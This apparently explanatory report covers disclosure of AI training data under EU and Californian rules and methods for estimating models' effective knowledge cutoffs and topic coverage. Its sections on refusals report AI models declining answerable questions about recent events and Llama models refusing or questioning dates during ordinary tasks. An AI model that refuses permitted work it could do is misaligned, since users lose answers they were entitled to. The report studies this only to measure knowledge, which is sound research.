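| Domains crawled | General types of site, and endings such as .com and .org | None listed |

The Swiss summary also has gaps. The institute ticked "yes" for crawlers and for synthetic data but did not name any crawler or generating model, and it gave no collection period or list of domains. Readers can fill some of these gaps from the data, most of which the institute publishes or promises to publish.

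OpenAI, Google and Meta are closer to Anthropic in what they disclose. In the summaries Maynard compares, which cover GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Muse Spark, all three companies report using public datasets, more than 10 trillion tokens of text, and images, audio and video. OpenAI and Meta also report training on user data, which for OpenAI comes from products such as ChatGPT and Codex. Maynard finds the public datasets checkbox nearly uninformative because every provider ticks it.

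Researchers still have to rely on developers' reported cutoff dates for practical decisions. *RE-SEARCH* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could work out the ideas in research papers they hadn't been trained on. It used only papers that appeared after 31 August 2025, later than the reported cutoffs of all six models tested, which included GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Google's Gemma 4. It left out newer models because they might have been trained on the papers. If a model's actual cutoff was later than reported, that model may have had an unfair advantage.

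### How good are the summaries?

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, turned the EU form into 242 checks. A summary gets one point for meeting a check, half a point for partly meeting it and none otherwise, and important fields count more. The checks for clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness count toward a transparency score. The checks for accessibility and comprehension count toward a usefulness score, which reflects whether a reader could act on the information. The researchers averaged the scores across eight sections and converted the two totals into grades from A+ to F.

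In January 2026, researchers searched extensively and found only four documents labelled as training-data summaries, none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They added a document on Microsoft's Phi-4 that had a similar structure. An earlier version of Apertus scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33% and 25%. Where the form asks about public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

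A high grade means a provider filled in the form well, but a reader may still learn little about the model's knowledge. Bria AI scored 87% and 95% for describing a model it had trained only on licensed data, for which the form requires little information. The researchers also couldn't check the answers against the training data of closed models. One researcher scored each summary, and a second then went over the scores with the first. This probably catches slips, but it's a weaker test of the method than having two people score independently.

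The AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group where Blankvoort and Pandit work, has continued the grading. By early December 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, 64 of them with grades. These are the results for some leading models:

| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus 1.5 | B+ | A+ |
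| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

The best grades on the full list go to smaller developers, such as the French company Pleias, which got A+ twice. In AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic did best on document quality and data processing. It scored only 36% for transparency on public datasets and 24% for usefulness on crawled data, the two sections that would help most in working out what the model was trained on.

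Other large developers had similar weaknesses. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported in August that no provider had listed the websites it crawled, although the form asks for them. Most said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but didn't say which version. Common Crawl releases new versions regularly, so knowing the version would show how recent the pages were and let anyone check whether a particular page was included. Google also used one document for a whole family of models, even where the models differed significantly, so it is hard to tell which dates and datasets apply to which model.

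### Enforcement so far

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries nor taken part in informal talks with the office. If the replies are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself.

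Approaching enforcement has probably encouraged companies to publish summaries. The lab's count rose from a handful in January to 39 in early August and 80 in December. In August, MiniMax was the only Chinese provider with a summary the lab could find, but DeepSeek had also published one by December.

However, the lab also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which it has found none, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 14 Google models. The lab calls this list preliminary. Some of the summaries may exist but be hard to find, because there is no central register and providers publish them on their own sites, wherever and in whatever format they like. OpenAI, for example, put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act rather than with its model documentation.

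In August, the summaries' average grade for transparency was C, and most grades for usefulness were between C− and D. The lab concluded that most providers were treating the summaries as a formality to avoid real compliance. It has campaigned for fuller disclosure, so it isn't neutral, but anyone can easily confirm that the domain lists are missing.

### California's law and the Transparency Index

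Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems to post documentation about their training data. The law applies to systems released or substantially modified since the start of 2022, including free ones. The documentation must include a high-level summary of the datasets that covers their sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, and whether they contain copyrighted, licensed, personal or synthetic data.

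The California law is in one respect more demanding than the EU form about the age of data. Developers must give the period in which they collected the data, state whether collection is continuing and give the dates when they first used the datasets. But a collection period doesn't show when people wrote the text, which is the weakness Gebru and colleagues had in mind. A high-level summary can also give one long period for many datasets.

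The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic posted under the law describe their data in general terms, so they add little to a knowledge map. xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing that it would force the company to give up trade secrets.

A third source is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers have compiled since 2023. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), they contacted 23 companies and scored 13 against a list of indicators. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers changed the indicators between editions, so the fall doesn't come entirely from companies disclosing less.

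Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI dropped from the top two places in 2023 to the bottom two, while AI21 Labs and Anthropic rose to the top. The companies did poorly on training data, as they had in both earlier editions. The index covers much more than data, so Anthropic's high rank is compatible with its weak grades from the AI Accountability Lab.

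These scores come from December 2025, before most large developers had filed an EU summary. They also apply to older models, such as Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Llama 4. A new edition might well show somewhat higher scores on data, since the EU form requires companies to disclose at least the types of sources they used.

### Should developers disclose more?

One main reason developers keep details of their training data secret is competition. The choice and mixture of data affect how good a model is, so a rival could save time and money by copying them. The Commission partly accepts this argument, and requires less detail about some sources to protect trade secrets.

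The other reason is litigation. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and a published list of domains would show other site owners whether they might have a claim too. The AI Accountability Lab found that none of the summaries it had read by August mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training. Wanting to avoid lawsuits is understandable, but it is a poor argument for letting a company keep the list secret, because secrecy prevents owners from finding out whether the company used their material unlawfully.

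Disclosure could help those owners and everyone else who depends on the models. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) notes that privacy regulators can't tell whether a model may have learned from sensitive data, and that researchers struggle to understand what goes into these models. With disclosure, users could also better decide when to check an answer.

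Some developers may not know enough about their own data to describe it. The UK's data protection regulator spent two years examining leading developers and found that many didn't sufficiently understand whether their training datasets contained personal data, according to the National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model*. Those developers probably also couldn't say how many documents they have on a given topic, such as Portuguese tax law, without new work.

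The trade-secret argument for withholding information seems strongest for the exact data mixture and filtering methods. It is much weaker for the Common Crawl version or the latest date of each major source, which would reveal little about how to build a good model. Developers could also publish rough amounts of text by subject, year and language without naming any websites. These figures would be more useful for mapping a model's knowledge than the present summaries, and would help rivals or litigants less than a full list of sources.

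Apertus shows that a developer can publish much more. The Swiss institute behind it uses only permissively licensed data and has no secret data mixture to protect, so a commercial company might have more to lose by publishing as much.

### What could a user learn about Swiss tax law?

Apertus 1.5 is a favourable case for judging how far to trust a model on Swiss tax law, because the institute's summary is among the fullest available and puts special emphasis on legal data.

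The pretraining data ends on 28 April 2026, so it can't contain the text of a tax ruling from May 2026. A ruling from March 2026 may be missing as well, because the legal datasets could be much older than the collection as a whole. One of them, Multi-Legal-Pile, first appeared in 2023, and unless its maintainers have updated it, it contains nothing about later changes in the law.

The listed datasets include Swiss court decisions, as well as statutes, contracts and other legal texts from several jurisdictions. The institute used no licensed data, so the commentaries that legal publishers sell to tax advisers are probably absent. It also removed pages from websites that had opted out of AI crawling, even from copies collected years earlier. The training data may therefore contain more official legal text than practical advice on applying it.

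The amount of training text in each language reflects how common that language is on the web. Swiss tax law is published in German, French and Italian, but the training data probably contains far less about it in Italian than in German. An Italian-speaking user might get a better answer by asking in German, though only a test could confirm this.

The institute also used a training technique meant to stop the model from reproducing passages longer than 50 tokens word for word. This reduces copyright problems but also makes the model a poor source for the exact wording of a long section of the tax code.

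The summary does not show how many documents deal with tax, which cantons they cover or what the model retained from them. A researcher with access to the data could search it for relevant documents, as Kusuma and colleagues did for Pythia, though searching 17 trillion tokens would be a large job. Swiss municipalities can change their tax rates from year to year, so a system should look up the current rates whatever the training data covers.

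Claude Opus 5's coverage of Swiss tax law is much harder to judge from what Anthropic publishes. Its summary doesn't mention law as a subject, and its reference to sites from "a range of different countries" would be accurate whether the training data included every published Swiss tax ruling or none. Opus 5 might still give better answers than Apertus, since a developer can train a very knowledgeable model on poorly documented data. To find out which to trust, the user would have to test both on Swiss tax questions with known answers.

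## When does a model's knowledge really end?

Developers usually state a single cutoff date for all subjects, but a model can be up to date on football and years behind on building regulations. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, give the example of someone who takes tax advice from a model with a stated cutoff in 2023, without realising that its knowledge of the tax code ends in 2022. They define a model's effective cutoff for a source as the date of the version that best matches what the model has learned. Later researchers have measured effective cutoffs in other ways, and their dates for the same model don't always agree.

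### How old facts get into new data

Much of the text in training data comes from Common Crawl. A new crawl contains many pages that nobody has edited for years and copies of text that has since changed at its source. Cheng and colleagues found that crawls from 2023 contained many versions of Wikipedia articles dating back as far as 2016. The date of a crawl therefore shows only how recent its text could be.

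Developers also deduplicate their datasets, which removes repeated text but often misses copies that differ slightly. For example, two snapshots of the same article may differ only in their citation numbers. The creators of C4, a dataset built from an April 2019 web crawl, kept only one copy of any three-sentence passage, but Cheng and colleagues still found two documents in it that shared such a passage and differed only in spacing. Another dataset, RefinedWeb, excludes every page from Wikipedia's own site but contains copies of its articles from other sites. If five old copies of an article survive alongside one current version, the old facts appear in the training data five times as often as the new ones.

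Training data also covers its last few months thinly, which Anthropic accounts for by giving a separate date for reliable knowledge. All three causes tend to make the effective cutoff earlier than the stated one.

### Dating a model by its Wikipedia articles

Cheng and colleagues estimated effective cutoffs by checking which version of Wikipedia a model predicts best. Their method has five steps:

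1. Take 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles and download each one as it stood every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
2. Measure the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version.
3. For each month, discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the results and average the rest. This removes oddities such as an article that briefly became a redirect to another page.
4. Rescale the monthly averages so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
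5. Take the month with the lowest value as the effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln P(token | the tokens before it))

where the sum runs over all the tokens. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

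Suppose an old version of an article reads "The mayor is Ortiz" and a newer one reads "The mayor is Chen", and count each word as one token. If the model gives each word of the old sentence a probability of 1/2, its perplexity on that sentence is 2. If it gives the first three words of the new sentence 1/2 each but "Chen" only 1/32, the changed name doubles the perplexity to 4.

Averaged over thousands of articles, the differences are much smaller. Here are some invented results for a model with a stated cutoff in 2023:

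| Version of the articles | Average perplexity | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | 12.4 | 0.6 |
| January 2020 | 11.6 | 0.2 |
| January 2021 | 11.2 | 0 |
| January 2022 | 11.8 | 0.3 |
| January 2023 | 13.2 | 1 |

The rescaled value for January 2020, for example, is (11.6 − 11.2) / (13.2 − 11.2), or 0.2. This model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia is January 2021, but the values for 2020 and 2022 are nearly as low. Cheng and colleagues recommend treating the result as a range of dates when the minimum isn't sharp. Rescaling lets readers compare the curves of different models, but it hides how large the original differences were.

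### What the Wikipedia method found

The models in the original study date from 2021 to 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest, but their training data was open enough for the researchers to check the results.

Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J were all trained on the Pile, an open dataset that includes three copies of a Wikipedia snapshot from March 2020. The method estimated a cutoff of March 2020 for all three models. On *New York Times* articles, perplexity began to rise in early 2020, when the Pile's web crawls end.

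RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia snapshot from March 2023, yet its perplexity was lowest on article versions from mid-2019. To find out why, the researchers searched the training data for text that closely resembled 5,000 Wikipedia articles and matched each piece to the most similar monthly version. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text came from versions before 2023, mostly through web crawls.

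Removing duplicates from training data can make a model's knowledge older. A second version of Pythia was trained on a deduplicated Pile, which no longer had the extra copies of the 2020 snapshot. Older copies from the web then had more influence, so the effective cutoff moved earlier.

The method gave consistent dates with as few as 100 articles, but not with 50. A researcher could therefore probably use it to estimate a model's cutoff for a single subject, such as medicine, if Wikipedia has enough regularly updated articles about it. Within both the Pythia and LLaMA families, the date was the same for small and large models.

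The method requires access to a model's token probabilities, which developers of closed models often withhold. Checking the results also requires the training data. *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), a post by Ai2, the institute that makes the open OLMo models, quotes Marone as saying that his team also tried the method on closed models but couldn't verify the results.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, repeated the method on some newer open models and found even larger gaps. Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data ends in December 2023, had its lowest perplexity on articles from May 2019. For OLMo2-7B, with the same end date, it was September 2018. Over 13 models, old and new, the method's date was 2.71 years away from the end of the training data on average. The five models based on the Pile were only six months out, so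 the average for the other eight was about four years.

The researchers also tried a simpler test based on verb tense. They gave each model phrases such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probability of "was" or "were" with that of "is", "are" or "will". The model's implied current year is the first year for which the present and future forms are more probable. On average, this was within about 10 months of the end of the training data.

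van Adrichem and colleagues present this as an improvement, and it is a better way to estimate when the training data ends. But it gives one year for the whole model, so it can't show whether the model is further behind on some subjects. The perplexity method also answers a different question, namely which version of the articles is most familiar to the model. A model that has seen 40 copies of an article from 2019 and two from 2023 would probably find the 2019 text more familiar, but might still have learned the name of the new mayor. To find out whether it gives the old name or the new one, someone has to ask.

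### Testing models on the news

Black-box methods work by asking questions, so they can be used on any model the public can access. *LLMLagBench* contains 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven a week. The researchers began with about 80,000 news items, had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from them, and kept those that nobody could reliably have answered in advance. One question they kept asks for the date the actor Adan Canto died. They rejected a question about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021 because it falls on 5 May every year.

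The researchers told each model not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Another language model then scored each response 0 for no overlap with the correct answer, 1 for partial overlap or 2 for full agreement. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators.

A statistical technique called changepoint detection then finds the dates at which the average score shifts. It puts the scores in order of event date, divides them into segments with different averages, and adds a penalty for each extra break so that it doesn't treat random variation as a change. Suppose the average scores over six weeks are 1.6, 1.7, 1.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. With a single average of 0.9, the squared errors add up to 2.98. With a break after the third week, the averages are 1.6 and 0.2, and the squared errors add up to 0.04. The break reduces the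 total by 2.94, so the technique would report it if the penalty was smaller than that.

Grok-4 gave the clearest result of the three models below. Its average score was about 1.7 until the stated cutoff of November 2024, then fell in two steps as its refusal rate rose from 6.5% to 77%. The cutoff date the model gave for itself was about a year too early.

Claude Sonnet 4 had two breaks, in February 2023 and December 2024. The second is close to the stated cutoff, which the researchers took to be January 2025, though Anthropic has also given March 2025. The researchers suggest that the first break may mark the end of an initial round of pretraining, which Anthropic then followed with more selective updates. If so, the model's knowledge would have begun to decline almost two years before the stated cutoff.

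GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had a single break in September 2023. Its stated cutoff is much later, July 2024 according to *LLMLagBench* and June 2024 according to Gao and colleagues.

Refusals explain more of the change in Claude Sonnet 4 than in GPT-OSS-120B. If every refusal scores zero, dividing the average score by the share of questions a model attempted gives the average quality of its actual answers:

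| Model and period | Average score | Refusal rate | Score per attempted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, to February 2023 | 1.25 | 28.7% | 1.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, to December 2024 | 0.93 | 46.8% | 1.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after December 2024 | 0.05 | 95.1% | About 1.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, to September 2023 | 0.72 | 5.9% | 0.77 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, after September 2023 | 0.19 | 32.2% | 0.28 |

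Claude refused many more questions about events after February 2023, but the answers it did give were just as good as before. It may have refused because it had less knowledge of these events, or because it was more cautious about recent events even when it could answer. The averages don't show which explanation is right. GPT-OSS-120B's pattern is more dangerous for users, because its answers got much worse after its break and it still attempted about two thirds of the questions.

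### Why do so many models break in February 2023?

Results from other models weaken the idea that Claude's first break marks a phase of its training. Of the 35 models tested, 11 had their first break on either 19 or 26 February 2023. They come from nine developers: AI21, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Mistral, Moonshot and OpenAI. Nine companies are very unlikely to have independently ended a phase of training in the same two weeks, especially for models released more than a year apart.

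They may have used some of the same data. RefinedWeb, for instance, contains web pages up to February 2023, so models trained partly on it or a similar public collection could all have less information about later events. The researchers' explanation would then be partly right, but the date would come from a shared source, and we could infer little from it about Anthropic's own training schedule.

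Another possibility is that less news from the web reached the models' training data. The questions come from 11 news outlets, including the *New York Times*, which Common Crawl stopped collecting after copyright complaints. Other publishers may also have restricted access. These changes would reduce coverage, but probably not for so many models in the same fortnight.

The questions may also have become harder around that time. Shared breaks on other dates make this more plausible, since a run of unusually obscure questions could easily shift several models' breaks to the same date. GPT-OSS-120B's only break, on 3 September 2023, is on the same day as breaks in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two Llama models. Three models from different developers have a break on 11 March 2024.

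But harder questions should have affected every model to some extent, and Grok-3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash show no break in 2023. These models may have known the news well enough that somewhat harder questions made no visible difference. Researchers could settle the matter by writing new questions about late 2022 and early 2023, using different news outlets, and checking whether the break remains. Until someone does, the February 2023 date is poor evidence about how Anthropic trained Claude.

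Other errors seem less serious. Some answers can be guessed, such as the winner of a tennis match between two named players. The scoring model can also give too much credit to a wrong answer, such as that George Foreman is still alive when the question asks for the date of his death. The researchers estimated the effect with a model fine-tuned from one of Mistral's. It got full marks on 7.9% of questions about events after its cutoff, which isn't enough to hide a large drop in scores.

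### An audit using financial data

*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) presents a black-box audit for people who test investment strategies on historical data. A model told to act as though it were September 2008 may have learned about the market crash that followed from its training data, which would make its decisions look much better than they would have been at the time.

The audit covers 15 models from seven developers and 258 months, from January 2005 to June 2026. For each month, each model is given the American economic data that was available then and prompted to make predictions. The data appears in four forms: with its date and other identifying context, with the date alone, with neither, and with a false date five and a half years from the real one. Comparing the four shows whether a model's predictions rely on the data provided or on memorized information about the period.

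Adding the date clearly affected the predictions of all six 2026 models. With Claude Sonnet 5, for example, it widened the gap in the share of pessimistic predictions between crisis months and calm ones by 33 percentage points. Older models could recall a period without using that information in their predictions. Llama 3.1 70B could recall market outcomes up to December 2023, but showing it the date had no clear effect on its predictions.

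To measure the effective cutoff, Jia uses a separate test that gives the model only a date and prompts it, usually 20 times, to say how the market moved afterwards. The effective cutoff for this task is the last month for which the model gives an outcome in more than 10% of its replies. Because a model could be guessing, Jia reports a cutoff only if the model's answers about earlier months are right more often than chance. Three small Llama models failed this check.

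The other 12 had effective cutoffs between December 2023 and October 2025. Seven of them also have a stated cutoff:

| Model | Stated cutoff | Effective cutoff in the audit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | June 2025 | 6 months early |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | January 2026 | October 2025 | 3 months early |
| GPT-5.4-mini | August 2025 | September 2025 | 1 month late |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | October 2024 | 4 months early |
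| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | June 2024 | 7 months early |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | May 2024 | 8 months early |
| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | None |

Anthropic publishes two kinds of cutoff date, and for the two Claude models Jia used the earlier kind, which marks the end of reliable knowledge. The audit still put the models' cutoffs three and four months before those dates. For Haiku 4.5, the gap would be nine months if measured against July 2025, the later date Anthropic has given. The audit dates from July 2026, so it doesn't cover newer models such as Claude Fable 5.1.

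The whole audit cost $19.30 for GPT-5.4-mini, $29.45 for Haiku 4.5 and at least $115 for GPT-5.5. Companies that depend on a model's knowledge of a subject could afford a similar audit for that subject, though they would need to write suitable questions.

The dates are less exact than they look, partly because the 10% threshold is a convention. For nine of the 12 models, any threshold between 5% and 20% gives the same cutoff to within a month, but for Kimi-K2.6 the choice can move it by as much as nine months. Another cutoff moved by four months after a change to the setting that controls how random the model's replies are. The test also covers only a single subject, and a model may answer correctly about an election but incorrectly about market movements from the same month.

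*LLMLagBench* is a partial check on the audit because it covers two of the 12 models for which the audit gives an effective cutoff. It finds the last break for Gemini 2.5 Flash in June 2024, the same month as the audit's cutoff, and the last break for Llama 3.1 70B in September 2023, three months before the audit's cutoff. News questions and market questions can thus lead to the same date, which makes Google's January 2025 cutoff for Gemini 2.5 Flash look too late for at least these two kinds of knowledge.

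Using the wrong cutoff can change what a test seems to show. Jia also asked models to work out the dates of undated economic data. Claude Sonnet 5 apparently managed this for 69% of the 17 months from February 2025 onwards, which were supposed to be after its cutoff. But nine of those months were within its measured memory, and it succeeded for only three of the eight later months.

### DeepSeek's missing date

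In the model card for its V4 models, DeepSeek (2026) says the pretraining data came from public and licensed sources but gives no cutoff. Gao and colleagues took a date from the company's public training summary, which states that DeepSeek collected some of the data no later than about May 2025. Jia put the effective cutoff of DeepSeek-V4-Flash at July 2025.

A model can't remember what happened after its developer stopped collecting data, so if both dates describe the same model and all of its data, at least one must be misleading. DeepSeek's date is approximate and covers only "some" of the data, so the rest may include later material. The audit's date could also be two months too late. The audit checks that a model's answers are better than guesses for earlier months as a whole, but a few correct guesses about June and July would be enough to extend the cutoff.

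The difference hardly matters to a user deciding whether to search, because any question about the middle of 2025 should trigger a search. It matters more to a researcher who needs test material the model hasn't seen. Gao and colleagues used only papers newer than both dates.

### How refusals hide knowledge

Developers train models to decline questions about recent events because a refusal is usually better than an invented answer. This makes a model safer to use, but it also makes it harder to measure where the model's knowledge ends. If a developer trains a model to refuse all questions about events after October 2023, a test will show a sharp break there even if the training data includes a good deal about November.

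Something like this may have happened with GPT-4o. *LLMLagBench* reports only one break for the model, on 29 October 2023, almost exactly at its stated cutoff, and the model refused 99% of the questions after that date. A trained rule could have produced this result, so the match may not independently confirm OpenAI's date. Gemini 2.5 Flash also refused 99% of questions after its last break. The financial audit has the same problem, because refusing to report outcomes lowers a model's recall rate.

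Refusal rates differ a lot even between closely related models. Google's Gemma 3 models with 27 billion and 4 billion parameters have the same stated cutoff, August 2024. After its last break, the larger one refused 46% of questions and the smaller one 13%. The smaller model's answers were mostly wrong both before and after the break, so its lower refusal rate doesn't mean it knew more.

Models can also refuse questions that have nothing to do with recent events. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) studied the line giving today's date in the hidden text before a conversation, and found that Llama's version of this text places a fixed knowledge cutoff of December 2023 just above that line. With some dates, including one in the year 3846, Llama models began refusing to answer or questioning the date in tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. Wherever a date lowered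 their accuracy by at least 10 percentage points, between 11% and 52% of their responses contained this kind of language. Four other families of models also had a cutoff next to the date, but none lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy. Anyone who looked only at the Llama models' scores might have concluded that they couldn't do the mathematics.

A tester can reduce the problem by publishing refusal rates beside the scores and by repeating refused questions as multiple-choice questions that require an answer. The test then needs enough questions to distinguish knowledge from lucky guesses. For open models, a tester can also measure perplexity, which avoids refusals because the model only has to read a text.

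### Knowledge after the stated cutoff

Models sometimes know about events after their stated cutoff. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that this can spoil tests of forecasting ability. Researchers often ask a model about events after its stated cutoff and count a right answer as a successful forecast, but the model's training data may have included news reports of those events.

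Their example again uses GPT-4o. They asked the August 2024 version when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. They then added a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the user's question, that gave the model's knowledge cutoff as November 2023. It then correctly answered that the two had met on 15 November at a summit in San Francisco. Officials had announced the meeting only on 8 November, after the model's stated cutoff of October 2023.

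This suggests that the model had later knowledge that its earlier answers didn't show, but it isn't proof. Paleka and colleagues point out that the press was already discussing a visit by Xi in October, so the model might have guessed the date of the meeting from the date of the summit. The new instruction may only have made it more likely to guess. A fairer test would ask about many surprising events from November and compare the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on events from after its release.

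A model can have information from after its stated cutoff. The cutoff may apply only to pretraining, while the fine-tuning examples come from later months. A product's system prompt can also contain recent facts. The prompt for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly said that Donald Trump took office in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024 (Paleka et al.).

A model's release date is a safer limit, as long as the developer doesn't change its parameters afterwards and nobody adds newer facts through a prompt or a search. When it isn't practical to wait for events after the release, Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of at least a few months after the stated cutoff.

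By this standard, the test that Gao and colleagues built from research papers leaves little margin for GPT-5.4, one of the models tested. Its stated cutoff is August 2025, and the test admits papers from September. But the researchers favoured papers published as late as possible, which makes it less likely that the model had seen them.

A knowledge map may therefore need two dates for the same subject. The model's answers become unreliable after the earlier date, so a system should start searching from there. The model can't have seen material from after the later date, so only questions from that period are safe for testing prediction. For GPT-5.5 and financial markets, the first date would be about June 2025, six months before OpenAI's stated cutoff, and the second would be the day OpenAI released the model.

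## Which subjects are thinly covered, and does that predict errors?

A model can be wrong about facts that have been public for decades because its training data contains very little about them. If coverage predicts errors, anyone with access to the training data could map much of what the model knows by counting documents, without questioning the model. Experiments on older open models suggest that this would work fairly well. The evidence on commercial models is less direct because outsiders can't count the documents.

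### Counting documents in open data

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured the coverage of a fact by counting the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Software called an entity linker matched different names for the same person or place. It took about three weeks to process 2.1 terabytes of text on a machine with 128 processor cores.

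The count is a rough measure, since a document can mention Dante and Florence without giving his birthplace. When the researchers read one matching document for each of 300 trivia questions, a third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. They also dropped questions with no matching documents, assuming that the software had made a mistake, so the study can't show how models handle facts that are absent from the training data.

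Counting mentions of the subject alone is easier but less useful. Across all questions, accuracy also rose with this count. But among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning only one of them did not predict accuracy. Some facts about a person can be well covered while others are obscure. When Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, it named the right university but gave the wrong title and year.

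### Does accuracy rise with the count?

Kandpal and colleagues tested two families of open models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo, on two sets of trivia questions. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of questions that had about 10 relevant documents in the training data, and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000. Accuracy rose roughly 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase in relevant documents. At that rate, a dataset five times as large with the same mix of subjects would add only about 7 points.

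The rare questions don't seem to be confusing, which could otherwise have explained the models' errors on them. On one of the question sets, people were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models. People had the background text in front of them, so their accuracy doesn't show that the facts are easy to remember.

A retraining experiment gave stronger evidence. The researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a web dataset from 2019. They then chose 100 questions from each band of coverage, deleted every relevant document, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, but both models did badly on questions that had had few. The deletion removed about 30% of C4, and this loss of training made the second model slightly worse in general,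 but probably not by enough to explain the large drops.

Kusuma and colleagues found that the number of training documents about a fact is a much better predictor of whether a model will get it right than the fact's mere presence in the training data, which is a poor predictor.

### Estimating coverage when the data is closed

Page views are a common substitute for document counts. Calderon and colleagues used them to separate popular facts from rare ones, and the question set PopQA does the same. Links between subjects in a public database are another substitute. For example, *Automatic Question-Answer Generation for Long-Tail Knowledge* (2024) selects rare subjects from Wikidata, a database of linked facts, instead of searching a model's training data.

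Page views and links usually measure attention to the subject of a question, so they probably share the weakness of counting subjects alone. A page about a famous physicist may get a million visits a month, but hardly anyone has written about his brother-in-law's job. Searching the web for the subject and answer together comes closer to a document count, but search engines only estimate their totals, and the results include pages that a developer may have filtered out of the training data.

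A tester could also count documents in an open dataset and assume that a private one is similar. Kandpal and colleagues found good support for this assumption when they compared document counts for the same trivia questions in five open datasets of the time. The rank correlations ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, so a fact with thin coverage in one dataset usually had thin coverage in the others. They used counts from one of these datasets to estimate coverage for GPT-3, whose training data is private, and found the same link between document count and accuracy.

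The method may work less well for current models, since developers now add licensed and synthetic data that open collections don't contain. It should still be good enough to identify subjects that need testing.

### Why facts seen once set a floor under errors

The result from Kalai and colleagues in the first section links coverage to errors. The share of birthdays that appear only once in the training data puts a lower limit on the error rate of a model fresh from pretraining. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proved an earlier version that didn't allow for questions or for the answer "I don't know".

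Suppose the training data contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays. Of these, 20 million concern someone whose birthday appears nowhere else in the data. The singleton rate is the number of these one-off statements divided by the total:

sr = 20 million / 100 million = 20%

This is a share of statements. The share of people is much higher, because celebrities account for many statements each. The argument then has four steps:

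1. Estimate how often a question will concern someone missing from the data. Take one statement out of the collection at random. That person is missing from the remaining statements only if this was their only one, which has a probability of 20%. If new questions arise in the same way as the training statements, about 20% of them will therefore concern people the model has never seen. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing.
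2. Work out the chance of a lucky guess. One person's birthday reveals nothing about another's, so the model can only pick one of 365 dates, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.
3. Ask whether the model will guess. Pretraining makes a model's output resemble its training text. If that text always gives a date, the model will give one too, even for people it has never seen.
4. Multiply the probabilities. The expected error rate is 20% × 364/365, or about 19.9%.

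The full theorem allows for bad luck in the sample and for a model that doesn't match its data perfectly. With a probability of at least 99%,

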